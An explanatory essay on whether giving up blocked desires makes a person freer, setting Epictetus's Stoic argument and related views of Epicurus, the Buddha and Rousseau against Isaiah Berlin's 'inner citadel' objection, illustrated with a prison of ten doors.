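# Can a person become freer by ceasing to want what is blocked? Berlin's objection to the inner citadel

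## What does it mean to become freer by wanting less?

People usually think of becoming freer as a change in their circumstances, such as when a government repeals a law or a jailer unlocks a cell. Some ethical and religious traditions hold that a person can also become freer by ceasing to want what they cannot have, because the obstacle then no longer blocks anything they want. Stoic philosophers in Greece and Rome taught a version of this idea, and Christian ascetics and Buddhist sages practised others. Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), a British philosopher and historian of ideas, argued that such a change may bring serenity but not freedom, because the options that were closed to the person remain closed. Spisiak (2023), in *Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Humanism*, uses "renunciation" for the view Berlin rejected, that being free is the same as giving up desire.

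### Wants and obstacles

A desire is a state of mind that tends to show itself in several ways. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea, so she will typically make herself a cup. If she can't have one yet, she feels the urge to get one, finds the lack of it unpleasant and notices her thoughts returning to it. Philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies makes her state a desire. According to the most widely held theory, it is the tendency to act, so wanting something means being disposed to take whatever steps one believes likely to bring it about. A person can have that disposition and do nothing, like someone who craves a mango but has none in the house and can't face going to the shop.

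Giving up a desire is harder than giving up an attempt. A prisoner who no longer tries the gate may still want to go through it, and would leave if a guard left it open. On the action-based theory, she has lost the desire only when she would no longer be inclined to leave through an open gate. People also deceive themselves by pretending they never cared about what others have denied them, while they go on wanting it. The philosophical puzzle concerns the person who really has lost the desire, because only that person can claim that the obstacle no longer frustrates her.

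A preference compares two things, while a desire concerns one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the form of a preference as "Agent A prefers X to Y". A prisoner may prefer the workshop to the laundry without wanting to go to either. An adaptation is a change in preference that happens because the preferred thing is unavailable. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey describes the standard case as one in which people scale back their desires to fit what is probable or at least possible.

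An option is something a person could do or become if they tried. Berlin compares an option to a door, which is open or closed whether or not anybody wants to go through it. An obstacle closes the door. A blocked desire is a desire for an option that is closed to the person.

Scholars disagree about which obstacles take away freedom. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1958) counts only those that trace back to other people. Berlin thought it eccentric to call a man enslaved or coerced because he cannot jump more than ten feet into the air, or cannot read because he is blind. Whether a man too poor to buy bread lacks freedom, or only money, depends in Berlin's view on whether other people's arrangements made him poor. Several later philosophers, and the economist Amartya Sen, treat any inability as a lack of freedom. In the prison example below, a warden has locked the doors, so the obstacles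 count on either view.

### Two ideas of freedom

Berlin's lecture separates two questions about freedom. The first is how large an area a person can act in without interference from others. This is negative freedom, the absence of obstacles, above all those put there by other people. The second is who or what controls what the person does. Berlin called being one's own master in this sense positive freedom.

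The answers can differ. A liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects alone in most of what they do, giving them a good deal of negative freedom but no self-government. A self-governing community might regulate nearly everything. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin said that to people who think of freedom as self-government, it matters comparatively little how much control there is, provided that they or their representatives exercise it. He saw no way to reconcile the two views.

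Self-mastery also has a private side, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) illustrates with a driver. She turns left at a fork and right at a crossroads, with no traffic or roadblocks and nobody making her go either way. But she is addicted to cigarettes and desperate to reach the tobacco shop before it closes, and the detour will probably make her miss a train to an appointment she cares about. She is free in the sense that nothing external stops her, but she lacks self-mastery because she is acting on a craving she would like to be rid of.

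Renunciation seems to make a person freer in the sense of self-mastery. Someone who has no wants that the world can frustrate seems to be in full command of herself, whatever anyone does to her. The same conclusion also follows quickly from a definition of negative freedom that most people would readily accept.

### Ten doors

On one definition, a person is free if nothing prevents them from doing what they want. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, wrote something close to this, and Berlin thought that John Stuart Mill in effect held it too. The definition sounds like a plain statement of negative freedom, but it makes freedom depend on wants as well as obstacles, so a person can become freer either by removing an obstacle or by ceasing to want what it blocks.

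Suppose a prison has ten doors and the warden leaves four open. A prisoner wants to go through five of the ten, but only two of those five are open, so she can satisfy 40% of her wants. If she stops wanting to go through the three locked doors, she can satisfy both of her remaining wants, or 100%. The same four doors are open as before.

If W is the set of doors she wants to go through and O is the set of open doors, the share of her wants that she can satisfy is |W ∩ O| / |W|, the number of wanted doors that are open divided by the number of wanted doors. Dropping a locked door from W reduces the denominator but not the numerator. As long as she wants at least one open door, she can reach 100% by dropping every locked door from W, however few doors are open.

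Some variations on the example show how little the share has to do with the prison:

| What happens | Doors open | Doors wanted | Share of wants she can satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 of 10 | 5 | 40% |
| She gives up the three blocked wants | 4 of 10 | 2 | 100% |
| The warden unlocks the three doors instead | 7 of 10 | 5 | 100% |
| She gives up the three wants, and the warden then locks the two open doors she never wanted | 2 of 10 | 2 | 100% |

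If the share measures her freedom, she gains as much by losing three wants as by having three doors unlocked, and a warden who locks two more doors takes nothing from her if she doesn't want what is behind them. If she hears of a sixth, locked door and starts to want what is behind it, her share falls from 40% to 33%, although nobody has locked another door. If she wants nothing at all, the share can't be computed, but she still counts as free under the definition, even with all ten doors locked, because nothing prevents her from doing what she wants.

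The definition is all-or-nothing and doesn't include percentages, which are one natural way to turn it into a matter of degree. The all-or-nothing version has the same problem, though, because under it the prisoner is unfree before she gives up her three wants and free afterwards.

Counting doors is also a crude measure of freedom, as Berlin knew. In a note to the lecture, he remarked that possibilities of action are not separate things like apples, which one could list exhaustively. He thought that the extent of a person's freedom depends on how many possibilities are open, how hard each is to carry out, how much it matters in the person's plan of life, how far deliberate human acts open or close it, and what value the person and their society put on it. Some of these factors depend on the person's own concerns, so freedom is harder to measure than the prison example suggests. The argument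 here depends only on the point that no door opens when the prisoner gives up her three wants.

Defenders of negative freedom usually respond by slightly changing the definition, so that a person is free to the extent that nothing prevents them from doing whatever they *might* want to do. The three locked doors then count against the prisoner's freedom even after she has lost interest in them, because she might have wanted to go through them, or might want to again. Other philosophers keep the link to actual wants and accept that one can become freer by desiring less. They then have to address the case of the contented slave, who wants only what the master allows and so seems to be free by their definition.

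### Feeling freer, being better off and being freer

Renunciation is appealing largely because it is easy to confuse three claims about the prisoner: that she feels freer, that she is better off, and that she is freer. People may confuse them because they are often true together in ordinary life. When the warden unlocks the three doors she wanted, she probably feels freer at once, her life improves, and she can do more. If she instead stops wanting those doors opened, some of the claims can be true without the others.

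She quite likely feels freer. Felt freedom is the experience of being unobstructed, and a person who never tries a locked door never feels obstructed by it. But the experience can mislead in either direction. A prisoner who doesn't know that the warden has unlocked the workshop will feel shut out of it, even though she could go in. How free people feel is a question for psychology, and one could start by asking them, but their answers would not settle how many doors are open.

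She may also be better off. Wanting what one can't have is unpleasant, often for years, and if the doors are going to stay locked, it is hard to see what she gains by pining for what is behind them. Whether losing a want improves a life depends on what makes a life go well, which philosophers dispute. Some tie well-being to the satisfaction of preferences, but few of them think that satisfying just any preference will do. But being better off need not mean being freer. Berlin insisted that "liberty is liberty", and neither happiness nor a quiet conscience. He was writing about people who give up some of their freedom for the sake of justice or equality. He thought that they may be right to do so, and that what they get may more than compensate them, but that "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed". Someone who thinks the prisoner did well to give up her three wants can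 therefore still agree with Berlin.

Berlin disputes the Stoic claim that a person who stops wanting what is blocked becomes freer. Evidence that people who renounce their desires are calm, or report few frustrations, doesn't settle this, and neither does a good argument that renunciation is wise. Whether renunciation brings calm and whether it is wise are separate questions that need their own answers.

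### How the want disappears

The example leaves out how the prisoner lost her three wants. She might have thought about her situation and deliberately trained herself out of them, or someone else might have removed them. In the reprinted lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) imagines a tyrant, or a "hidden persuader" working on customers, who conditions people into losing their original wishes and embracing the form of life he has invented for them. The figures for the prison are the same in both cases, at 40% before and 100% after, with four open doors throughout. Anyone who defines freedom by actual wants must either say that the tyrant has liberated his subjects or add a condition about how the wants were lost.

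There is also a middle case, in which a person's desires change without anyone deciding to change them. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and comes to think they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster uses this story as the model for a whole class of preference changes. He argues that a drive the fox is unaware of brings his desires into line with the world, whereas a Buddhist deliberately sets out to change them. Much real adaptation is probably like the fox's, and people who have adapted this way may not realize it.

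These differences matter a great deal if freedom is self-mastery. A woman who has trained herself out of a desire can say that she rules herself, but the tyrant's subject cannot truthfully say so. The philosopher John Christman bases his account of positive freedom on this contrast, judging a desire by how it was formed and never by its object. It is unclear whether even he would consider the prisoner who renounces by choice free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a person's desire is free when she arrives at it by weighing other reasonable options that were genuinely available to her, and the three locked doors were not available to the prisoner. The history of a want does not affect negative freedom, because it does not change how many doors are open, though it may help us decide whom to blame.

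### Desires that are themselves in the way

Nothing blocks the driver's desire to reach the tobacco shop, since the road is clear and the shop is open. But the desire itself stops her from catching a train that she has better reason to catch. If the craving vanished at the crossroads, she would lose interest in the shop and become able to reach the station. This is a much better case for saying that a person gains freedom by losing a desire. A strict defender of negative freedom will still reply that no one was ever stopping her from driving to the station.

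The prisoner's three wants, as the example describes them, are blocked but don't get in the way of anything else. Few real desires are like this. Suppose that one of her open doors leads to the library, but she is so preoccupied with the locked gate that she can't read there. Her desire to leave is then blocked, and it also keeps her from reading. If she gave it up, the gate would still be locked, but she might be able to use the library. Somebody who saw only that she was doing more with her days could easily conclude that renouncing the gate itself had made her freer.

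## Why did the Stoics hold that giving up desires makes a person free?

Epictetus, the Stoic who had most to say about freedom, came from Hierapolis in Asia Minor and was once a slave of Epaphroditus, an administrator at the Roman emperor Nero's court. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus*, he gained his freedom, taught in Rome until he was forced to leave Italy, probably by the emperor Domitian's ban on philosophers, and then ran a school at Nicopolis in Greece until he died around 135 CE. His pupil Arrian wrote up his classes as the *Discourses*, and the short *Handbook* is an abridgement of them.

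Stoicism was about four centuries old by then. Its founder, Zeno of Citium, had taught that only the wise are free and that everyone else is a slave. Epictetus argued for this claim from a definition his pupils would have found ordinary.

### The argument

The fullest version is the chapter on freedom in the fourth book of the *Discourses*, which Standard Ebooks' *Book IV* gives in English. A free person, Epictetus begins, lives as he wishes. Nobody compels or hinders him, he gets what he desires, and he never runs into what he wants to avoid. Aristotle had reported living as one likes as the democrats' idea of freedom, and Cicero, in a line that a note in the Perseids text quotes, had defined liberty as the power to live as you wish. From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

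1. A person is free only if nobody and nothing can hinder or compel them.
2. Anyone who desires something that other people or events control can be hindered, because whoever controls it may withhold it.
3. Other people and events control what happens to a person's body, property, reputation, offices and family.
4. Nothing outside a person controls what they judge to be true and good, or the desires and intentions that rest on those judgements.
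5. So a person is free only if they desire nothing except what depends on their own judgement.

To judge whether a person lives as he wishes, Epictetus tells his pupils to ask whether anybody *could* get in his way, not just whether anybody is in his way now. A man who neither complains nor flatters anyone may still be like a slave enjoying the Saturnalia, the winter festival when Roman slaves had a few days of licence. His master is away and will come back. By "master" Epictetus means anyone with power over something the man desires.

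This test is much stricter than the one in the prison example. Epictetus would still call the prisoner a slave after she had given up her three blocked wants, because the warden could lock the other two doors tomorrow. Unlocking all ten doors wouldn't free her either. Epictetus also wouldn't measure her freedom in percentages. Frede (2011) explains in *A Free Will* that the Stoics thought freedom has no degrees and that a single misplaced attachment is enough to lose it. They held that a person's beliefs and desires form one connected system, so one false belief about what is worth having undermines the rest.

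Epictetus argues that people do not become free by getting more of what they want, and he illustrates this with a life story. A slave longs for his freedom and thinks it will make him happy. Once freed, he has nowhere to eat and starts flattering people for dinners. He then wants a gold ring, the mark of higher rank, and after that a military command. At the end of his career he enters the senate, which Epictetus calls the finest and most splendid slavery of all. Even the emperor's friend sleeps badly, and when he dines at the palace he fears being beheaded. At each stage the man gets what he wanted and acquires something else that others can take from him. Epictetus concludes that people gain freedom "by removing the desire". The story exaggerates, since some people do stop wanting more once they have enough. But even a contented senator would not be free by Epictetus's standard, because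 the emperor could still ruin him.

### What is "up to us"?

*The Handbook (Encheiridion) of Epictetus* opens by dividing everything into what is up to us, such as opinion, pursuit, desire and aversion, and what is not, such as body, property, reputation and public office.

In the *Discourses*, Epictetus defends the division by questioning an imaginary pupil. He first asks whether anyone can make the pupil assent to something false. For a Stoic, to assent is to accept that things are as they appear. The pupil agrees that nobody can. Epictetus then asks whether anyone can force him to go after something he hasn't chosen, and the pupil says that someone could by threatening him with death or chains. Epictetus replies that the threat would fail if the pupil despised death and chains, and that despising them is the pupil's own act. The pupil then tries a simpler case, in which he sets out to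 walk and someone stops him. Epictetus never counted walking among the things that nobody can hinder. He grants that the pupil is no longer walking, but says that the other man has stopped only his body, as he might stop a stone.

That reply works only if the pupil is something other than his body, and Epictetus thinks he is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he identifies the person with *prohairesis*, or volition, the capacity to make choices. Volition is by nature unhindered, because a compelled decision would not be a decision. Anyone who believes that she is a body as well as a chooser will say that a man who grips her arm is hindering *her*, so she can understand the argument and still reject it here.

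Frede explains how volition can be free by nature when nearly everyone is a slave. Nature, he says, designed human beings to become free. Children aren't born with reason, and while acquiring it they also pick up false beliefs about what is valuable from the people around them. They therefore enslave themselves before they have ever been free. From then on, the sight of money or the prospect of disgrace forces their assent. Scholars still disagree about what the unhindered choice is. Frede takes it to be the choice to assent to an impression, while Blackson (2025), in *Epictetus, the Early Stoics, and Frede's Argument for the First Notion*, argues that it is the choice to exercise one's ability to use impressions.

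The Stoics also believed that earlier causes fix everything that happens, so an action can be "up to us" even if we could not have done otherwise. O'Keefe (2016), in *The Stoics on Fate and Freedom*, explains how Chrysippus, the third head of the school, reconciled this with responsibility. A push starts a cylinder rolling down a slope, but it rolls because of its own shape. Similarly, an impression may prompt an action, but what a person does depends on their character. Wise and foolish people are equally responsible for their actions in this sense, though only the wise are free. O'Keefe imagines a virtuous father who has promised his daughter a slice of cake if she finishes her dinner. Because of his character, he cannot break his promise to save the cake for himself. The Stoics would say that he lacks nothing worth having, since the ability to do wrong is a defect.

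Susanne Bobzien, a historian of ancient philosophy, writes in Der Neue Pauly's *Freiheit* (1998) that freedom in Greek political and ethical thought meant the opposite of dependence on something else. The idea never included a choice between alternative courses of action, she adds, so the Stoics did not use the word to mean the number of options open to a person.

### The slave who is freer than his master

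Epictetus applies the argument to a senator who has twice been consul, the highest regular office in Rome. The senator, who was born free and owns many slaves, is outraged to be called a slave. He asks who could compel him except Caesar, the master of everyone. Epictetus replies that the senator has just admitted to having one master, and that sharing him with the whole empire only makes the senator a slave in a large household. He then asks whether the senator has ever been in love, and ever flattered his own slave girl and kissed her feet. If he has, she had power over something he wanted, so by the definition she was his master, although he could have sold her.

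The reverse case is Diogenes, the Cynic philosopher whom pirates captured and sold. As Epictetus tells it, Diogenes scolded the pirates for feeding their captives badly. When they put him up for sale, he looked for a slave rather than a master, and he told the man who bought him how to dress and how to bring up his sons. Epictetus compares him to a ship's helmsman, whom everyone on board obeys because he has the skill. Diogenes was in charge because he knew how to live and his owner did not. An owner can still have his slave whipped, but Epictetus answers that nobody can do wrong without suffering for it, because a man who chains another human being damages his own character. This argument will persuade only those who already accept the Stoic view that wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer more than a whipping harms the victim.

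The stronger part of Epictetus's case is that Diogenes had thrown off "all the handles of slavery". If someone seized his property, he would let it go rather than follow it, and he would have given up his leg or his whole body in the same way. When a listener asks Epictetus, a former slave, whether he is free himself, he says that he prays to be but still values his poor body too much.

A slave can be contented without being free by this standard. In the same discourse, Epictetus describes tame lions whose keepers feed them and lead them about, and says that the more comfortably such a lion lives, the more slavish its condition. The lion's comfort depends on its keeper, so the lion is not free. Epictetus contrasts it with caged birds that starve themselves or escape at the first opening. But the birds fit the theory badly, because they want to fly where they choose in the open air, an outer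 freedom that any birdcatcher can take away, and Epictetus admires them for refusing to live without it.

### The tyrant

Long's *Epictetus* (2002) translates two scenes from the first book of the *Discourses* in which a ruler tries to frighten a Stoic. In the first, a tyrant threatens to chain the man's leg. Someone who valued his leg highly would beg for pity, but the Stoic tells the tyrant to go ahead if he thinks it worthwhile. When the tyrant insists that he is the master, the Stoic answers that Zeus has set him free, and that he gives the tyrant the same kind of attention he gives his water jug. In the second, an emperor orders a senator to take off his broad-striped toga, the sign of his rank. The senator changes into a knight's toga, and then a plain one. When the emperor tells him to remove that too, he stands naked and offers up his body, because he has nothing left that the emperor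 could use to make him afraid.

A threat works because the victim wants to keep what it would take away. Epictetus takes this to show that the emperor's power over a man comes from the man's own desires. People fear Caesar, he says, only because Caesar can kill, exile or imprison them.

Epictetus uses the image of a fortress in the opposite way from Berlin. In his discourse on freedom, the acropolis is the stronghold inside us from which our attachments rule, and he says we must tear it down by treating body, property, children and friends as things that belong to others. He then asks why he should demolish the real tyrant's fortress as well: "If it still stands, what does it do to me?" He knows that the guards and the prison are still there, but he differs from Berlin on whether they make the wise person less free.

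### What the Stoic gives up, and what he keeps

When one of Epictetus's pupils asks whether he must stop desiring health, Epictetus says that he must. The Stoics used "desire" in a narrow sense. As *Desire and impulse in Epictetus and the Older Stoics* explains, desire (*orexis*) involves judging that an object is good and that having it is beneficial, while impulse (*hormê*), in its narrower sense, involves judging that a particular action is appropriate. In the *Handbook*, Epictetus tells learners to suspend desire for the time being and to keep acting from impulse. A Stoic who has given up the desire for health may still take his medicine, but he no longer believes that his happiness depends on being healthy.

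He also has a reason to take it. The Stoics classed health, wealth and public office as "indifferents", because people can use them badly and can live well without them. But they called some of these things "preferred", since living creatures generally need them. On Frede's reading, looking after one's health is a good even though health itself is not, because a person who does so plays their part in the order of the world. Epictetus compares such people to ball players, who know that the ball is worth nothing but chase it as hard as they can because they care about playing well.

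The Stoic protects himself from frustration through "reservation", which means that he intends, for example, to recover his health unless God wills otherwise. In O'Keefe's example, a father sets out to fetch the promised cake. If he trips on the way back and ruins the last slice, his desire is not thwarted, because he wanted the cake to arrive only if God willed it.

A Stoic prisoner might well walk out through an open gate, so on the action-based theory of desire she hasn't stopped wanting to leave. She has lost only the belief that she needs to be outside to live well. Stoic renunciation is therefore less drastic than it looks. It is also much less like that of the fox who calls the grapes he can't reach sour, since she doesn't have to pretend that being out of prison would be bad.

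But reservation also makes it suspiciously easy to be unhindered. If the prisoner wants to leave by the gate *provided that nothing prevents it*, no lock can frustrate her. The same is true if she wants to go through all ten doors on that condition and the warden has locked every one. She makes her wants match her circumstances perfectly by adding a clause to them. Epictetus would reply, correctly, that the clause is sincere and very hard to live by, but she is still locked in.

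Reservation is hardest to accept when it applies to other people, since Epictetus includes wives and children among the things that are not one's own. When someone objects that Odysseus wept with longing for his wife, Epictetus answers that if Odysseus really wept, he was miserable, and that no excellent person is miserable. Long finds Odysseus's grief natural and even reasonable, and concedes that he has no completely persuasive reply to the objection. But he warns against reading Epictetus as a man who would give up anything for tranquillity. Epictetus first asks how to follow God in a world that God has arranged for the best, and tranquillity is part of his answer. Someone who doubts providence could accept every step of the five-step argument, which doesn't mention God, but would have much less reason to think that the freedom was worth what they had to give up for it.

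### Ethical or political freedom?

Bobzien describes the Stoic idea of freedom as a political idea that philosophers carried over into ethics. Slavery and tyranny originally meant domination by other people. Moral philosophers put the passions in the tyrant's place, and the Stoics took this to its extreme by demanding independence from every false desire. Frede likewise says that the Stoics obviously did not mean that only the wise are free in the legal or political sense. The Stoic definition of freedom as a power to act on one's own does have legal connotations, because the Greek word for "power" can mean lawfully delegated authority. But the law here is divine, and it makes the wise person something like a free citizen of God's world, whatever his status in Rome.

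A. A. Long connects the doctrine more closely with politics. In Literary Hub's *What the Stoic Philosophers Knew About Being Free*, an extract from his translation of Epictetus, he notes that Stoicism began in Athens after the city had lost its independence to Macedonia, and that philosophers there turned from legislation towards personal well-being. He adds that it was radical, in a slave economy, to say that wisdom rather than legal status separates free people from slaves. He also argues that Berlin's negative and positive freedom come so close together in Epictetus that each entails the other, because a person who wishes only for what is up to them is both beyond coercion and their own master. This follows if coercion means only frustrating someone's wishes. But Berlin also counted removing options that a person might have wanted, and on that view someone can have complete self-mastery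 and very little negative freedom.

In *The Inner Citadel* (1992), a book on the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, the French historian Pierre Hadot stressed that the Stoics trained themselves to act for the common good as well as to accept what happens. Epictetus's examples support him. Socrates served as a soldier, and when the tyrants of Athens sent him to arrest a man named Leon, he refused, expecting to die for it. Epictetus also praises Helvidius, a Roman who, he says, fared better than the man who killed him. The doctrine had political consequences because it helped people disobey, which is a practical problem for a ruler when many do it. But Epictetus defines freedom without reference to laws or institutions, so by his definition a good constitution does not make anyone free.

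### Epicurus, the Buddha and Rousseau

Epicurus, whose school was the Stoics' main rival, also recommended wanting less, but for quite different reasons. He told a friend that the way to make a young man called Pythocles rich was to reduce his desires instead of adding to his money, a remark the Stoic Seneca preserved in one of his letters. The advice treats wealth as a relation between what one has and what one wants, much like the share of wants in the prison example. Epicurus valued wanting less because he thought that a pleasant life is one without pain or anxiety, and that the desires worth keeping, such as those for food and shelter, are easy to satisfy. He did say elsewhere that freedom is the greatest fruit of self-sufficiency. But an Epicurean still regards his bread as a real good, and because somebody could take it away, he has a master by Epictetus's test.

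The Buddha taught that craving gives rise to suffering and that a person who lets go of craving finds release. He meant release from suffering and the cycle of rebirth, whereas Epictetus meant freedom from hindrance and command. They also differ about who is freed. In an early sermon, the Buddha argues that the body cannot be the self because nobody can simply decide how their body is to be, and Epictetus makes almost the same argument. But the Buddha extends it to feelings, intentions and consciousness and finds no self there either, while Epictetus stops at volition, which he says is who we are.

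Rousseau comes closest to the Stoics in wording. In *Emile* (1762), his treatise on education, he writes that the truly free man "wants only what he can do" and does what he pleases. But he denies that wisdom lies in simply reducing one's desires, because a person who wanted less than they could do would leave some of their powers idle. He wants desires and powers to be equal, and he counts bodily strength among the powers. He also thinks that dependence on other people harms freedom, while dependence on things does not. Epictetus makes no such distinction, and speaks of a fever and a tyrant as occupying the same kind of fortress. Rousseau would treat the prisoner's locked doors differently from her inability to fly over the wall, because a warden locked them.

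## What is Berlin's objection to the inner citadel?

Berlin gave "Two Concepts of Liberty" in 1958 as his inaugural lecture as professor of social and political theory at Oxford. For much of its third section, "The Retreat to the Inner Citadel", he speaks in the voice of someone retreating. The speaker gives a sensible-sounding reason for each step back, and Berlin gives his own verdict only near the end. He makes much of his argument through images, which serve different points, and some are fairer to the Stoics than others.

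### The shrinking kingdom and the wounded leg

The speaker in Berlin's lecture has aims he can't achieve because natural laws, accidents, other people or institutions get in his way. He compares himself to a ruler whose frontiers are "long and insecure". If he pulls them in, he will have less to defend, so he decides to strive for nothing that he can't be sure of getting. Renunciation can feel like a gain in self-mastery because the ruler now controls all of his kingdom instead of part of it, much as the prisoner went from satisfying 40% of her wants to satisfying 100%, but he gained that control by giving up territory.

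A tyrant then threatens to take the speaker's property, imprison him, or exile or kill the people he loves. The threats fail because he no longer cares about property or prison and has "killed within myself my natural affections". Only his reason or soul is left, and neither force nor malice can reach it. Berlin grants the Stoics their main practical claim, that a tyrant can't bend such a man to his will. By including love among the things the man must give up, he also makes clear how much he loses.

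The next image is harsher. A man with a wounded leg can end the pain by healing the wound or by cutting off the leg. If he cuts it off and trains himself to want nothing that requires a leg, he won't feel the lack of it. Both treatments stop the pain, but only healing leaves him able to walk. Unlike the image of the kingdom, this one shows that a person can lose an ability without feeling the loss. The speaker considers amputation only where a cure is "too difficult or uncertain", and in that case it may well be the right choice, even though it takes away the man's ability to walk.

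The comparison holds only if what the ascetic gives up is as plainly worth having as a leg. Epictetus would deny that money, reputation or even a leg is plainly worth having.

Berlin finds the same pattern in politics. A country that can't protect its trade may decide to need nothing from abroad, and its leaders may call this independence. Berlin describes such policies as a search for security, which people have also called a search for freedom. The country may be safer because a blockade can no longer hurt it, but it still can't import anything.

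### The locked house

Near the end of the section, Berlin drops the speaker's voice and describes a man who escapes an enemy by going indoors and locking every entrance and exit. The man may be freer than if the enemy had captured him, but Berlin asks whether he is freer than if he had defeated the enemy, and expects the answer no. Someone who says that renunciation made her freer therefore has to say what she is comparing it with.

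The image fits the prisoner less well than it first seems to. The man in the house locked the doors himself, so he has fewer options than before. The prisoner only stopped wanting to go through three doors that the warden had already locked, and her four open doors are still open. Berlin's image suggests that renunciation makes people less free, but his argument supports only the weaker claim that it doesn't make them freer. Renunciation does make someone less free if, to be safe, she also gives up things she could have had, for example by resigning from a job before anyone can dismiss her or by leaving a friend before the friend can leave.

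Berlin then argues that this retreat, taken to its end, leads to suicide. A man who shuts himself into too small a space will suffocate, and he can destroy everything through which the world could wound him only by killing himself. Berlin credits Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German pessimist, with seeing that total liberation of this kind comes only with death. If being free means having no frustrated desires, then the dead are as free as anyone can be. Berlin's argument is a *reductio*, which shows that a view must be false because it leads to an absurd result.

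The reductio works against that definition, but much less well against Epictetus. His wise person keeps the desire to judge and choose well, which Epictetus thinks nobody can frustrate, so the retreat from desire stops there. The mention of suicide wouldn't have embarrassed Epictetus either. He told his pupils that if there was too much smoke in the house, they could leave, because the door was open. He meant that a person who can leave has no reason to complain or be afraid, not that leaving makes him free.

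Berlin closes the section by pointing out that people can also overcome obstacles by removing them, which the retreating speaker has overlooked. A passenger may persuade somebody to make room for him in a railway carriage, and a ruler may conquer a country that threatens his interests. Berlin admits that conquest may be unjust and may enslave others, but insists that the conqueror increases his own freedom "in the most literal sense". The example is deliberately unattractive, in contrast to the ascetic, whose integrity and spiritual strength Berlin can admire while denying that he has gained any liberty.

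### Sour grapes

Berlin calls the doctrine a sublime but unmistakable form of sour grapes. He states it as the view that "a desire eliminated, or successfully resisted, is as good as a desire satisfied", which treats eliminating a desire and resisting it as if they were the same. A prisoner who has eliminated her desire to go to the yard no longer wants to go there, while one who resists the desire still has it but refuses to let it govern her. The second prisoner has the same five wants as before, so the share she can satisfy stays at 40%. If she has become freer, it can only be in the sense of ruling herself.

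Berlin connects the second kind of case with Immanuel Kant, who identified freedom with obeying a law that one's own reason lays down. Berlin sees "no very great distance" from the ascetic to Kant. That may be right historically, but the simple objection that one can't become free by wanting less applies only to the ascetic, because Kant doesn't ask anyone to want less. Berlin's objection to the Kantian tradition comes later in the lecture and concerns what happens when rulers claim to speak for a subject's rational self.

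Berlin also argues that belief in the inner citadel tends to appear when public life has become unusually cruel or barren. His examples are Greece under Macedonian rule, Rome after the end of the Republic, and the small German states after the Thirty Years War, where people who cared about human dignity went into "a kind of inner emigration". This is a plausible explanation of the belief, but it doesn't count against the doctrine. People who have lost their political freedom have a motive for believing that freedom lies elsewhere, and they may still be right. The explanation also doesn't fit Marcus Aurelius well, who was a Stoic even though he ruled as emperor.

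### The mistake in the lecture

In his 1958 lecture, Berlin rejected almost the same definition of liberty that he had begun with, a mistake he hadn't noticed. Near the start, the original text, as quoted by Mises Daily, says that political liberty is "simply the area within which a man can do what he wants". In the third section, he rejected the definition of negative liberty as the ability to do what one wishes, which he attributed to Mill. If it were correct, he said, a man who could do little of what he wished would "need only contract or extinguish" his wishes to become free.

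In *What is political liberty?*, a draft from the early 1950s published much later, Berlin (2006) had already written that to be free is "to be able to do whatever one wishes". He added that absolute freedom would be omnipotence, since nothing could resist an omnipotent person's wishes. By the same reasoning, a person with no wishes would also be absolutely free, but the draft doesn't consider this case. A few pages earlier, Berlin describes an obstacle as something that stops a person from following his "actual or 'potential' desires". Including potential desires solves the problem, because an obstacle can then limit a person's freedom even if she doesn't want what it blocks. Berlin seems not to have seen that he needed this solution.

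The philosopher Richard Wollheim pointed out the inconsistency in 1959, in an unsigned review for the *Times Literary Supplement*, and Berlin accepted the criticism. When he reprinted the lecture in 1969, he changed the opening definition to "the area within which a man can act unobstructed by others". He explained in a new introduction that the old wording expressed a common idea of freedom that wasn't his own, and that he had attacked this idea in the lecture without realizing he had also adopted it. He meant freedom to be the absence of obstacles to *possible* choices and activities. It depends on which doors are open and how far, not on whether the person wants to go through them.

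Berlin's correction wasn't thorough. Even in the 1969 text, he says the test of oppression is the part other people play in "frustrating my wishes". By that test, a tyrant who had changed his subjects' wishes would not be oppressing them, though Berlin plainly thought he would be.

The old definition can also mean two different things, which give different results for the prisoner. "The area within which a man can do what he wants" suggests counting the wants she can satisfy. Berlin's 1969 description of it, "the absence of obstacles to the fulfilment of a man's desires", suggests counting her blocked wants.

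| What happens | Blocked wants | Wants she can satisfy | Open doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| She gives up the three blocked wants | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| She gives them up, and somebody makes her want the two open doors she never cared about | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The warden unlocks the three doors instead | 0 | 5 | 7 |

If freedom is having few blocked wants, the prisoner becomes freer by renouncing them. If it is the number of wants she can satisfy, renunciation makes no difference, because she can satisfy two both before and after. But someone could double her freedom under this second definition by making her want to go through all the open doors, without unlocking any others. So a definition can rule out the Stoic's way of becoming freer and still be open to abuse by a persuader. Only the last column, a crude version of Berlin's corrected definition, stays the same whatever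 she wants.

### The Stoic and the dictator

Berlin moves from the ascetic to the tyrant within a few lines, as if they were examples of the same problem. In the Stoic Retreat Problem, I make myself free by changing what I want, while in the Deliberate Dictator Problem, somebody else changes my wants to make me free. Both challenge a definition that ties freedom to actual wants, but for different reasons.

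The Stoic Retreat Problem is about what the word "free" means. The old definition implies that the prisoner becomes freer by dropping her three blocked wants, and Berlin rejects it because he thinks she doesn't. His objection depends on that claim. Most people will probably agree with it once they think about the doors. A convinced Stoic won't, and Berlin has no further premise that would force him to agree. The examples of the leg and the locked house make the claim more vivid but don't prove it.

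The Deliberate Dictator Problem is that, under the definition, a government that had conditioned its subjects to love their confinement could truthfully say it had liberated them. Berlin grants that the tyrant would have made them *feel* free, but he calls what the tyrant has created "the very antithesis of political freedom". This is the more powerful objection for most readers because it doesn't require any view about sages. Someone who readily says that Epictetus freed himself will probably be reluctant to say that the tyrant freed anybody.

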